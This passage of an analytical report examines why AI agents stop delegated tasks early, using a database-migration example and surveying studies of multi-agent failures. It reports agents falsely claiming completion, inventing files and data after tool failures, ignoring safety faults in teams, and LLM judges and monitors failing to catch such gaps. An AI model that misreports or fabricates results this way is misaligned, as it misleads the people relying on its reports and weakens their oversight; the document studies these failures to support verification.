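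With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by a single agent. The difference was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across the study, agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe. When they saw a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's responsibility.

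On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap. Putting one coder in charge of safety worked better, and combining this with a written safety specification was the most reliable remedy. These results are roughly what the volunteer's dilemma would predict. But Srinivasan and colleagues point out that agents learn to follow instructions closely, and keeping to an assigned part can be sensible. A coder may leave a fault alone because it thinks the fault is outside its job, without expecting anyone else to repair it. The experiment also measured a choice between safety and cost, which is different from leaving a delegated task unfinished.

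Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, came closer to testing the expectation that someone else will put things right. They asked three models to find an identifier by following a chain of facts through a log, and began the prompt with a wrong guess that the log contradicted. In some trials, they falsely told the model that other models would review its answer and correct any errors.

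Announcing one reviewer changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and material. In the ninth, GPT-5.4 working with text from ordinary conversations, accuracy fell from 98 to 25 percent. The model adopted the wrong answer in only about 7 percent of those trials, so most of its failures were of another kind, which Shehata and Li describe as disengagement. GPT-5.4 may have failed to give the answer because it left the work to the reviewer, but the result does not rule out other explanations.

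Accuracy fell more widely when Shehata and Li told the model there were two or more reviewers. They also said these reviewers had already agreed on the wrong answer, so the drop probably reflects conformity more than an expectation that others would finish the work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was almost unaffected in every condition.

Neither of these experiments isolates the belief that somebody else will finish. *Handoff Debt* doesn't either, because the researchers chose when the first agent stopped. A direct test would give all agents the same migration, with the same awkward last batch, and vary only whether they are told that the principal can or cannot read the old format. If agents told that it can were more likely to leave the batch, even though finishing took the same effort in both groups, the belief would be the likely cause. Separately varying whether the principal has time to convert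 the records and whether it receives an automatic count would show how much "will" and "knows" contribute.

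## Mistaking the sub-goal for the whole task

A contractor can also stop at 900 records because it believes there are no more. Suppose the old database keeps 900 customers in its main table and 100 in an older table that the contractor has never opened. The contractor copies the main table, sees no errors and reports that the migration is complete. It had the skill and time to move the other 100, and would have done so if it had known they existed.

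An agent that mistakes a sub-goal for the whole task is sincere when it reports that it has finished, unlike one that knows it hasn't and claims otherwise. This sincerity doesn't help the principal, because a contractor can't disclose unfinished work it doesn't know about. The result is the worst of the earlier payoffs, the loss of 200.

### How the purpose drops out

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes a kind of system in which a person supplies the first task description, and agents then divide the work and delegate parts of it to each other. The agent that assigns a sub-task may therefore not be the ultimate principal, as *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) points out. Suppose the principal gives the migration to a lead agent, which hands the copying to a second agent.

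| Stage | Content | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| The principal's purpose | Switch off the old database on Friday without losing any customers | Nothing |
| The instruction to the lead agent | "Move the customer records to the new database by Friday" | The switch-off |
| The lead agent's division of the work | Create the new tables, copy the customer table, connect billing | The 100 records in the older table |
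| The instruction to the copying agent | "Run the copying script on the customer table" | The result that the script should produce |
| The copying agent's stopping point | The script ends without an error | Whether the records arrived |

This can happen without anyone being careless. The principal doesn't mention the switch-off because it seems irrelevant to how the records are copied. The lead agent looks for customers in the table called "customers". It passes on a command because a command is easier to follow than a description of a result, and the copying agent stops once it has run the command.

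The agents then report back up the chain, and each claim goes a little further than the one before it. The copying agent reports that the script ended without an error. The lead agent tells the principal that the customer records are in the new database, and the principal concludes that it can switch off the old one. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern in a forecasting case, where agents worked in sequence and the later ones committed to a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

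The chain works only if two conditions hold. Let G be the principal's purpose, gᵢ the sub-goal given to agent i, and Tᵢ the test that agent i uses to decide when to stop. Then

g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ gₙ → G

Tᵢ → gᵢ for every agent i

The first condition requires the sub-goals together to be enough for the purpose. The second requires that an agent that passes its own test has reached its sub-goal. The migration breaks the first condition because copying one table is not enough for a safe switch-off. It would also break the second if the script skipped rows it could not read, because the script could then end without an error and leave records behind.

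Better tests for the individual agents would fix only the second condition. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which is about where human judgment has to enter automated systems, argues more generally that checking each component can't replace checking the whole, because accidents can happen even when every component works as designed.

### Why 900 records can look like all of them

The copying agent in the table has a command and a table name but not the purpose of the task, so it cannot tell a complete migration from one that is 100 records short.

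An agent that does know the purpose can still stop too early if its stopping condition tests only a sub-goal. It may understand that the principal wants to switch off the old database on Friday, and yet treat the end of the script as the end of the job. Miehling and colleagues recall an agent in a simulated workplace that could not find a particular user, so it gave another user that person's name. If the test is whether a user with the right name exists, the renamed user passes. (That agent may have realised that it was cheating, in which case it wasn't mistaken about anything.)

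A careful agent may know the purpose, distrust the script and count the records, and still miss part of the task. Suppose it finds 900 records in both the old and new main tables. The count is accurate, but the agent used the same incomplete list of tables to do the copying and to check it. Counting again won't reveal the missing tables, even if a second agent does it from the same list.

Such checks can be weak evidence that the task is complete, as some invented figures show. Suppose the contractor moves all 1,000 records 70 percent of the time and otherwise misses the older table. Every check passes when the migration is complete, but some pass more often than others when it isn't.

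| Check | Passes with 100 records missing (%) | Chance that the migration is complete after a pass (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The script ends without an error | 90 | 72 |
| The contractor counts, using its own list of tables | 100 | 70 |
| Someone else searches the old database for customers and counts | 10 | 96 |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. For the script it is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9), or about 0.72. The contractor's own count takes more work than glancing at the script's result, but it leaves the principal's probability unchanged at 70 percent.

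### When the fault lies with the principal

When agents delegate in a chain, the same result can complete one agent's task but only part of another's. The lead agent asked the copying agent to run a script on one table, and the copying agent completed that task. But the lead agent had agreed to deliver "the customer records", and it delivered only 900 of the 1,000. It seems fair to blame the last agent that had the missing requirement, or could easily have found it, and failed to pass it on.

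Sometimes the principal is at fault. It may be the only party that knows about an older table that also needs migrating, and the contractor may have no reason to suspect that the table exists. Or the principal may have agreed to an acceptance test that an incomplete migration passes, for example by promising to treat the job as done when the script ends without an error. A contractor that meets this test has a good defence, even if both sides are unhappy with the result.

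In other cases, the principal and the contractor share the blame. If the contractor sees two tables of customer records and copies one without asking, the principal wrote a vague instruction and the contractor guessed. Under open delegation, more of the blame falls on the contractor.

### The failures that Cemri and colleagues counted

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces (full records of what language-model agents did and wrote in a run) from seven systems. *ToMAS* (2026), a later study of the same data, lists the systems as AG2, ChatDev, MetaGPT, AppWorld, HyperAgent, Magentic and OpenManus. The 2025 paper closely analysed 150 traces and identified 14 kinds of failure, known as MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy).

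Human annotators labelled 15 traces and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model labelled the full set, with a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels. The table shows the kinds of failure related to stopping and to lost requirements, as shares of all the failures found.

| Kind of failure | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Ending the task too early | 6.2 |
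| Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2 |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1 |
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8 |
| Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8 |
| Not recognising that the task is complete | 12.4 |

The first three rows add up to 23.5 percent, and the two rows about lost requirements to 14.6 percent. Some failures in each group could have happened because the agent wrongly believed it had finished, but the labels describe what happened and rarely what the agent believed. An agent that ended early may have given up, and one that disobeyed the specification may have been unable to follow it. The last row covers the opposite error, in which an agent doesn't notice that it has finished. This was twice as common as stopping too early, so a rule that simply makes agents reluctant to stop would risk making this error more common.

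One example is a chess program that passed superficial checks but wasn't a proper game of chess. The stopping condition tested only a sub-goal. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the high-level objective, task success improved by 15.6%. This result is better evidence about the cause than the labels are, because it comes from changing the system.

Later work supports the categories more than the exact shares. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) repeated the labelling procedure with a different judge, GPT-5-mini, on conversations between small open models. The judge found specification or design failures in 88.2 percent of conversations, coordination failures in 67.8 percent, and verification or termination failures in 58.8 percent. These figures are much higher than the original ones, but the two sets aren't directly comparable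 because the new figures are shares of conversations, and one conversation can have several failures. The order of the three categories is the same in both studies.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to investigative agents and found that verification failures strongly predicted task failure. However, the shares it reports are almost identical to those of Cemri and colleagues, so they should not count as a second measurement.

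The high agreement between annotators may not extend to harder questions. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators identified which agent caused a failure and at which step. Their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on a different but similar scale, Krippendorff's alpha. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), experts judged whether agents working together had properly established the facts they relied on, and agreement was only 0.398 on another measure, Fleiss' kappa. In one group of 64 failures in that study, agents stated wrong counts without confirming them, much as the contractor does with its 900 records.

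Some of the categories also depend on how a system is built. The systems in the original study share a workspace and a central coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents with separate principals and private information, and concludes that three of the 14 kinds of failure, including loss of the conversation history, do not arise in these systems. Other failures take their place or get more severe. The model families in the original data, such as GPT-4o and CodeLlama, are also now old, so the shares are a poor guide to how often current agents stop too early.

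### What near-ideal delegation changes

If purposes mostly get lost when one agent instructs another, better delegation should make a large difference. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. The benchmark has 166 office tasks, such as collecting course data and turning it into a spreadsheet and a slide deck. A main agent can do a task alone or hand parts of it to sub-agents, which work separately and send back short summaries. For each task, annotators recorded which sub-tasks the main agent should delegate, when, and to what kind of sub-agent.

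In one condition the main agent decided all this for itself. In the "Oracle" condition it had to follow the annotators' plan. Ding and colleagues compared the two conditions using one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and also had that model do the tasks without sub-agents. The last three rows below are calculated from their scores, with the score without sub-agents set to 1.

| | Main agent decides | Main agent follows the annotators' plan |
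|---|---|---|
| Match with the annotators' plan (%) | 27.1 | 92.5 |
| Success rate | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Steps, with parallel work counted once | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| Cost | 2.2 | 3.2 |

With the plan, the main agent delegated almost exactly as the annotators wanted. It took fewer steps than the lone agent, which never delegates, but it cost about three times as much and succeeded about as often. Poor decisions about which agent should do what therefore don't explain much of this model's failure.

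This is weaker evidence about lost purposes than it seems. The annotators designed their plans to let sub-agents work in parallel and to keep the main agent's context short, and a plan can do both perfectly without telling any sub-agent what its work is for. The evidence also covers only what the main agent passes to sub-agents, not whether it checks what they return. Finally, the two conditions cover different tasks, because the scores count only tasks where the main agent delegated, 49 in one condition and 88 in the other.

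How a sub-agent's results return to the delegating agent seems to matter more. Ding and colleagues also compared delegation to specialised sub-agents with work by a lone agent, using eight models on every task, which gave 1,328 pairs of runs. Delegation turned failure into success in 130 pairs and success into failure in 124. Over half of those 124 failures, or about 5 percent of all pairs, were due to what they call delegated failure propagation, where a sub-agent's faulty or unverified output spreads through the rest of the work.

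In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol had a sub-agent gather data on the workload of teaching assistants. The sub-agent took only a few steps and returned an incomplete summary. Later sub-agents relied on that summary to build the spreadsheet and write the email. Each of them may have done its own part well, but the task failed after 41 steps. The same model completed the task in 21 steps when it worked alone.

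The effect of delegation varies widely by model. It lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate by 21.7 percentage points, and failure propagation explains 33 of the 45 tasks it lost. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures are 4.2 points and 14 of 22 tasks. But Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max each gained 10.2 points. Seven of Qwen's 20 newly solved tasks came from sub-agents that checked and repaired the work, so a sub-agent can also detect missing records after a handover.

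### Two research projects that the agents could not finish

Office tasks have a definite end, even if an agent misjudges where it is, but research often doesn't. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked for work good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tables of data has seen before.

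The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results on a scale from 1 to 6. The personas paper got a 2 and the detection paper a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. Mistaken completion does not seem to be the reason, because they did not believe that they had succeeded. Each could send its draft to a sub-agent that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it as a referee would, and in about fifteen rounds that reviewer never recommended acceptance. When the agents first submitted, they reported their own verdict as "Weak Reject"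 and listed what they would do with more time, which this report calls disclosing the remainder.

The agents underestimated the problems in their work. A weak reject suggests that a few more experiments might be enough, but the human experts found the choice of data and the reasoning unsound. The agents also ended parts of the work too soon. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It may have mistakenly treated the exploration as complete, even though it knew the project was unfinished.

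The agents failed more from inability than from stopping early. Kirgis and colleagues gave both agents another 24 hours, and the personas agent spent nine of those hours testing a new method, which failed. They also repeated the detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using software that restarted the agent if it stopped while it still had time and money. That agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days and still produced a paper with the same main faults. It is less clear what the agents lacked, and the co-authors disagree about whether it was creativity, judgement or the ability to drop an early idea.

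Neither explanation quite fits the change of goal in the detection project, where the agent was supposed to design a detector. When its attempts failed, it argued that no detector of that kind could exist and wrote a paper about the negative result. One of the original authors called this inference "a huge leap". The agent had openly replaced a goal it couldn't reach with one it could. Kirgis and colleagues accept part of the blame, because they required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had no answer. Producing a paper is only a sub-goal of answering a research question, and it was the one thing the agent could always deliver.

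The study covered only two projects. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions themselves in another way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They have published the reviews, and the logs for one project, so that others can check their interpretation.

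The logs also show agents losing track of requirements without any handover. The agents had instructions on the length of the paper, the time to spend on exploration and the use of outside reviewing tools. They acknowledged the rules on exploration early in the run but later ignored them, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this partly to compaction, in which the software shortens an agent's record of its earlier work to make room for more. An agent that works for several days in effect delegates the task to its later self, so the instructions need to be preserved there too.

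## Detecting unfinished work and finding its cause

A principal can't ask why 100 records are missing until somebody notices that they are. Falcone and Castelfranchi use the term "control action" for a check on whether another action succeeded, or whether a state of the world has come about or still holds. Timing matters, because a count on Wednesday can't detect a batch that the new database loses on Thursday.

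### Who checks the work

When a principal delegates a task, the control action can sit in four places.

| Who checks | What the check can miss |
|---|---|
| The contractor | Records it doesn't know about, and gaps it would rather not mention |
| A third agent | Anything outside its instructions or the evidence it receives |
| The principal | Problems in a procedure that it left to the contractor |
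| Nobody | Everything, until a customer complains |

The contractor can check with the least effort because it already has both databases open, but it won't look in a table it doesn't know about. The principal knows what the records are for, but it delegated the job to save its own time. A third agent has less reason than the contractor to hide a gap. But asking it to check is a second delegation, which it may also complete only partly. An auditor told to "check the migration" might compare the two main tables and stop there.

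Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that this choice can be implicit in the task, the agents' roles or their earlier dealings. They also consider a contractor more autonomous the more control actions the principal gives up or hands over to it. A principal that wants a very autonomous contractor may therefore end up with no independent check on the contractor's work.

In a chain of delegation, the principal may find that work is unfinished but not know where the problem arose. *COMODO* (Kafalı and Torroni, 2018) describes software agents that work together to trace the cause. In one example, Amazon commits to delivering a parcel to a customer between hours 12 and 36, and the courier UPS commits to delivering it between hours 31 and 45. If the parcel arrives at hour 40, UPS has met its commitment but Amazon has not. Kafalı and Torroni call this an improper delegation.

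The procedure follows the links from one commitment to the next, using only information each agent holds locally, and provably finds every improper delegation of a given commitment. It would catch a lead agent that promised the records by Friday but gave the copying agent until Saturday. It can't determine why an agent with a suitable deadline stopped early.

### The contractor's report as evidence

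A principal usually starts with the contractor's own report. The value of a claim like "the migration is complete" depends on how often contractors make it when they haven't finished. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured this in 9,876 recorded runs of customer-service agents, using a program to compare the final database with the state each task required. Advani calls a run a "false success" if the agent claimed completion but the final database didn't match the required state.

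False successes made up 45 percent of failed runs in the airline tasks, 47 percent in retail and 3 percent in telecom. To see what this means for a principal, suppose again that the contractor moves all 1,000 records 70 percent of the time, and that it always reports completion when it does. If it also reports completion in a share f of the other cases, the probability that the migration is complete, given such a report, is

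0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3f)

The report raises the principal's confidence from 70 to 84 percent with the airline rate (f = 0.45) and to 99 percent with the telecom rate.

In telecom, both the agent and the simulated customer could inspect the system and see the result. Advani suggests that this may discourage false claims. But telecom, with 15 false successes, was the only domain of this kind, and it differed from the others in other ways.

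The share of failures that were false successes also differed by model. It was 13 percent for GPT-5.2 and 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

On another benchmark, AppWorld, Advani found that false successes made up 75.8 percent of failed coding-agent runs, a higher share than in any of the three customer-service domains. That figure covers only runs in which the agent recorded success or failure, so it excludes 3,120 runs that ended with no status. It also excludes two agent designs that record success whenever they stop. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old.

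A contractor's admission that 100 records remain is usually better evidence than a claim of completion, because contractors seldom gain anything by saying that finished work is unfinished.

### Agents that invent results

In September 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents about agents running on Chinese models. The review, reprinted in The Straits Times as *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*, found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 that described behaviour such as deception, self-replication and testing of limits. Most were controlled experiments, many designed to expose failures, and two are relevant to delegation.

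One experiment was a simulated tender. Digital Trends reports that at least one false claim appeared in 84 to 88 percent of sessions, and that American models did no better. This appears to be the experiment in *Evolving Deception* (2026), where two agents with private descriptions of their abilities compete for a client's work in 50 scenarios. It shows how a principal could wrongly believe that a contractor can move all 1,000 records, but it doesn't measure false claims of completion, because the agents lied before any work began.

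*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the other experiment, which tested agents running on 11 Chinese and American models on 200 tasks, each with a built-in obstacle. The table shows averages across the models.

| Obstacle | What the agent did | Share of tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for opening a file is broken | Answered without reporting the failure | 62.5 |
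| The file doesn't contain the answer | Answered without reporting the problem | 76.4 |
| The file won't open, but a similar one will | Used the other file without saying so | 53.6 |
| There is no tool for downloading a file | Didn't report the failed download | 72.0 |
| | Invented the file | 22.3 |
| The file to download doesn't exist | Didn't report the failed download | 60.7 |
| | Invented the file | 45.0 |

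Guo and colleagues counted an invented file as honest if the agent gave any hint that it was synthetic. GPT-5 often invented files but labelled them, which kept its rate of undisclosed invented files at 5 percent or less. GPT-5 also judged all the answers, including its own.

Guo and colleagues count a final report as deceptive if it makes the task look more successful than it was, even if the agent made an honest mistake and didn't know it had failed. Some agents do seem to have known. In the ten runs that the paper examines closely, the logs contain lines such as "No results found!" before a confident answer. But those runs are selected examples, so they don't show how many of the other false reports were deliberate.

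Evidence from ordinary use is weaker. In March 2026, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, published a study based on users' posts on X. According to Common Dreams, the centre identified nearly 700 incidents of "scheming" between October 2025 and March 2026. Some users described agents that claimed to have finished work they couldn't do. One coding agent, CofounderGPT, repeatedly reported that it had fixed a dashboard fault, and it produced a fake dataset to support the claim.

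These posts show that false claims of completion also occur outside laboratories, but they can't show how often. Nobody knows how many uneventful runs the same users had, and people are more likely to post about a strange failure than a routine one. The researchers counted nearly five times as many incidents as in October, but part of the increase could come from more people using agents or more interest in the subject.

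In the FINDER study of December 2025, a controlled test, a team at the phone maker Oppo examined about 1,000 reports by "deep research" systems, which search for sources and write long answers. According to The Decoder, nearly 20 percent of the errors (not of the reports) involved plausible but invented content. One system gave an investment fund's return over 20 years as exactly 30.2 percent, although such a figure wasn't public. When a system couldn't access a database it had planned to analyse, it tended to fill the empty sections with made-up material.

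### Why a visible failure is easier to report

Two other experiments help explain when agents invent results. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to look up a value with a tool that never returned anything usable. They called a response dishonest if it presented an unsupported value without a warning, or gave a false reason for not answering. With a typical system prompt, 14.1 percent of responses were dishonest.

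No responses were dishonest when the tool returned an error status. When the status was "ok" but the value had been replaced with "[REDACTED]", 45.3 percent were dishonest. Many of these may have repeated "[REDACTED]" as if it were the answer, which Sethi and colleagues also count as fabrication.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four models with real files and databases on 30 tasks that each had another route to the correct answer. Across 2,100 runs, 45.6 percent of answers were correct, 17.3 percent were fabricated and 37.1 percent were honest failures. Agents fabricated an answer in 15.3 percent of runs when the operating system refused access to a file, and in 38.3 percent when a tool returned only part of the data without any error. In one example, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total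 for the whole table. The true total was $48,750.

The two studies seem to disagree about cut-off data. Sethi and colleagues found it the least dangerous of the hidden failures, with 3.5 percent dishonest responses, while Kaynar and colleagues found it the most dangerous fault. This is probably because Sethi and colleagues cut the response off before the requested value, so the model had no value to report, whereas the remaining rows of the sales table still looked complete. An export program that silently returns 900 customers creates the same problem for the contractor in the migration.

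### Confessions and status lines

Asking an agent for a separate account of what went wrong can improve its reporting. The Decoder describes OpenAI's experiments with "confessions", in which a model writes a follow-up note admitting if it made something up or was unsure. A separate note could help when the answer has to follow a strict format. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, removing format requirements, such as having to choose from fixed options, reduced unreported failures from 87.5 to 47.5 percent for one DeepSeek model and from 95 to 72.5 percent for Kimi K2.

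A contractor can't reveal the older table in its confession if it has never seen the table. A contractor that would lose its whole payment by admitting a gap also has reason to leave the gap out of its confession.

Sethi and colleagues tested a simpler method, adding a sentence to the prompt that requires the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "FAILED" before it answers. The share of dishonest responses fell from 14.1 to 0.87 percent. When the model wrote the status line, it was accurate at least 99.7 percent of the time, so a short program could use it to flag failures. But each task required only one value from one tool, and that value was always unavailable. An agent moving 1,000 records in ten batches would have to notice that one batch had failed before it could write "FAILED".

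General appeals to honesty also do little when the agent doesn't know that something is missing. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on models that state things they believe to be false. Further training on general anti-deception data and prompts that encourage honesty worked best. Kaynar and colleagues found that an honesty prompt reduced fabrication from 15 to 6 percent when the system denied access to a file. When the agent received partial data, the prompt didn't reduce fabrication (38 percent without it and 40 percent with it), because the agent usually hadn't noticed the gap.

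### Checking the parts and checking the goal

A principal that doesn't want to rely on the contractor's report can look for the records itself. If checking each one takes time, it can choose n of the 1,000 old records at random and look for them in the new database. With 100 missing, the probability that it finds at least one gap is

1 − C(900, n) / C(1000, n)

where C(a, n) is the number of ways to choose n records from a. For small n this is close to 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

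| Records checked | Chance of finding a gap if 100 are missing (%) | If 1 is missing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 61 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 72 | 1.2 |
| 22 | 90 | 2.2 |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

Nine checks are just enough to meet the earlier 0.6 threshold for deterring the contractor from stopping. Ignoring the cost of checking, the principal's expected payoff if the contractor stops anyway is −28 with nine checks, about 2 with 12, and 53 with 22.

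These figures assume that the principal samples from all the old records. If it samples only the main table, 22 checks can't reveal that the older table is missing. Sampling from the new database can't reveal this either, because it contains only the records that arrived.

Knowing how the work could fail makes sampling more efficient. If the contractor moves records in ten batches and either moves a whole batch or none of it, checking one record from each batch will always reveal a missing batch, with ten checks instead of 22. But if the contractor lost ten records from every batch, the same ten checks would find a gap only 65 percent of the time.

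A full comparison checks that every old record is in the new database with matching contents. Computers can do this quickly for 1,000 records, so sampling makes more sense when a person has to inspect each item. Counting the records isn't enough, because 900 customers and 100 duplicates also make 1,000 records.

Even a perfect comparison tests only a sub-goal, whether all 1,000 records have arrived. The billing program might still read from the old database, in which case switching that database off could stop the invoices. The principal could test its actual goal by disconnecting the old database for an hour on Thursday, without deleting anything, and watching what breaks. This trial might not reveal missing records that nobody needs during that hour, but the full comparison would.

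Kaynar and colleagues encountered the same limit when they added a second, stronger model to monitor the first. The monitor included a program that tested whether the figures in an answer appeared in the tools' output or followed from it. Overall, the monitor reduced fabricated answers from 17.3 to 10.8 percent and raised correct ones from 45.6 to 56.3 percent. With partial data, however, fabrication fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. A total of $32,000 does follow from the rows that the agent received, so it would pass this test. The monitor also intervened only after an error had appeared, and in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data it never intervened.

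### How well automated judges recognise incomplete work

Many developers use a language model to judge whether another has finished its task. Advani tested five such judges on the customer-service runs and measured their AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

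| Judge | Full record | Agent's closing message removed | Full record and task specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.529 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | Not tested |

Removing the agent's last message helped four of the five judges, which suggests that confident closing language misled them. When the judges compared a run that ended in an honest admission with one that ended in a false claim, they usually gave the honest run the higher failure score. Using such a judge to give rewards during training could teach agents to hide gaps.

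A much simpler classifier, trained on word patterns in labelled runs, reached about 0.83. Advani also reports that when each method flags 10 percent of runs for human review, the classifier finds 72 percent of false successes and the best judge only 13 percent. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the reported precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7 percent of the classifier's test runs but nearly half of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10 percent of its runs could find only about 21 percent of the false successes. The AUROC scores of 0.83 and 0.64 are a fairer comparison because AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes. The classifier also transfers poorly. Its AUROC fell to 0.70 or less when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse.

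These judges are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may do better. Results also seem to depend on what a judge has to compare. Kaynar and colleagues gave two judges the correct answer to each task and asked them to classify the agent's answer as correct, fabricated or an honest failure. The judges agreed on 94 percent of runs. When they had to name the agent's pattern of behaviour, such as drifting from the task, they agreed on only 67 percent. The difference suggests that models compare a result with a known answer more consistently than they work out what went wrong, although two judges can agree and both be wrong.

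### Changing one condition at a time

To find out why the contractor stopped, the principal can repeat the migration with one condition changed. This is easier with software, which can start again from the same state, than with a person, who remembers the first attempt. The table lists a test for each of the four causes.

| Change | Likely cause if the contractor now finishes | Another possible explanation |
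|---|---|---|
| Supply a program that converts the old format | Inability | The program also makes finishing cheaper. |
| Pay more for a complete migration | Inconvenience | The contractor searches harder and finds the older table. |
| State that the principal can't convert the old format | A belief that the principal can finish | The statement reveals that some records use the old format. |
| Repeat that the old database goes off on Friday | Mistaking the part for the whole | The reminder makes a check seem more likely. |

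Kaynar and colleagues ran a test of the first kind, using tasks in which agents lacked permission to read a file. When the researchers let the agents change the permission themselves, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent, so missing permission had caused most of its failures. Llama 3.1 8B's share rose only from 0 to 4.2 percent, so it also lacked something else, perhaps the skill to change the permission.

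Another experiment in the same paper is relevant to mistaken completion. It changed only what the tool returned, keeping the task and the point of failure the same. When the tool returned misleading partial data, agents fabricated 35.2 percent of answers and got 42.0 percent right. When it returned an explicit message that the data were unavailable, they fabricated 16.0 percent and got 60.5 percent right. The agents had the same abilities and instructions, so much of the difference probably comes from whether they could see that data were missing. The remaining 16 percent need another explanation, because those agents had been told the data were unavailable.

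Restating the purpose is a less direct test of the same cause. Telling the contractor "We are switching off the old database on Friday" might prompt it to look for other tables, but wouldn't help if it had no way to find them. A principal that knows about the older table could mention it. If the contractor then moved the other 100 records, it probably hadn't known about them.

Raising the reward is harder with a language model. Promising a bonus in the prompt changes the text the model reads but doesn't change the rewards that shaped it during training. A better test would train two copies of the model on the same tasks, deducting more for length from one copy's reward, and compare how often each left the last batch unfinished. Even then, the copy with the larger deduction might finish less often because it had learned to reason less, which could make it less capable. When Kaynar and colleagues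 removed the agents' written reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent.

A test of whether the contractor expects the principal to finish should mention the old format in both versions of the instructions, so that the contractor learns about the awkward records either way. One version could state that the principal can convert the format, and the other that it can't. A difference in results could still come from how important the work seems, since a job that nobody else can do may sound more urgent.

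Changing one condition at a time can also miss causes that act together. Suppose the contractor doesn't know about the older table and can't read its format. If the principal only supplies the conversion program, the contractor still moves 900 records because it never opens the table. If the principal only mentions the table, the contractor finds the records but can't convert them. Tested alone, each change appears to make no difference, although making both would solve the problem. Testing every combination of the four changes takes 16 versions of the task.

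Each version needs enough runs, because agents don't behave the same way every time. Suppose a change raises the share of completed migrations from 40 to 60 percent. With 20 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 15 percentage points, so a 20-point difference could easily be chance. With 100 runs of each, the standard error is about 7 points. Repeating a single migration tests only that migration, and others may have a different main cause.

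An easier first step is to ask the contractor how many customer records the old database holds. An answer of 900 suggests a mistake, and 1,000 suggests that it knew about the rest, although a contractor that wants to hide the gap could also answer 900. Its log may show which is true if it records the contractor opening the older table. Asking why it stopped is less useful. When a user confronted CofounderGPT about its fake data, it replied that it had been rushing "so you'd stop being angry". That may be the real cause, or just a plausible thing to write to an angry user.

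## Preventing partial completion and what prevention costs

Once a principal knows why 100 records are missing, it can choose a remedy for that cause. But most remedies work only if the parties agree on them before the contractor starts, when nobody knows what will go wrong. So the principal has to decide in advance which precautions are worth their cost.

| When | Remedy | Cause it mainly addresses | What it costs |
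|---|---|---|---|
| Before acceptance | State the purpose as well as the instruction | Mistaking the part for the whole | More questions, and less privacy for the principal |
| Before acceptance | Try the contractor on a sample | Inability | Some of Monday |
| Before acceptance | Say which work the principal can't or won't do | A belief that the principal can finish | One sentence, if the principal knows |
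| During the work | Require notice of a likely shortfall | Inability | Interruptions and false alarms |
| At the end | Pay only when the work passes a test | Inconvenience | A temptation to force the result |
| At the end | Have someone compare the result with the purpose and return what is missing | Mistaking the part for the whole | A second delegation and a delay |

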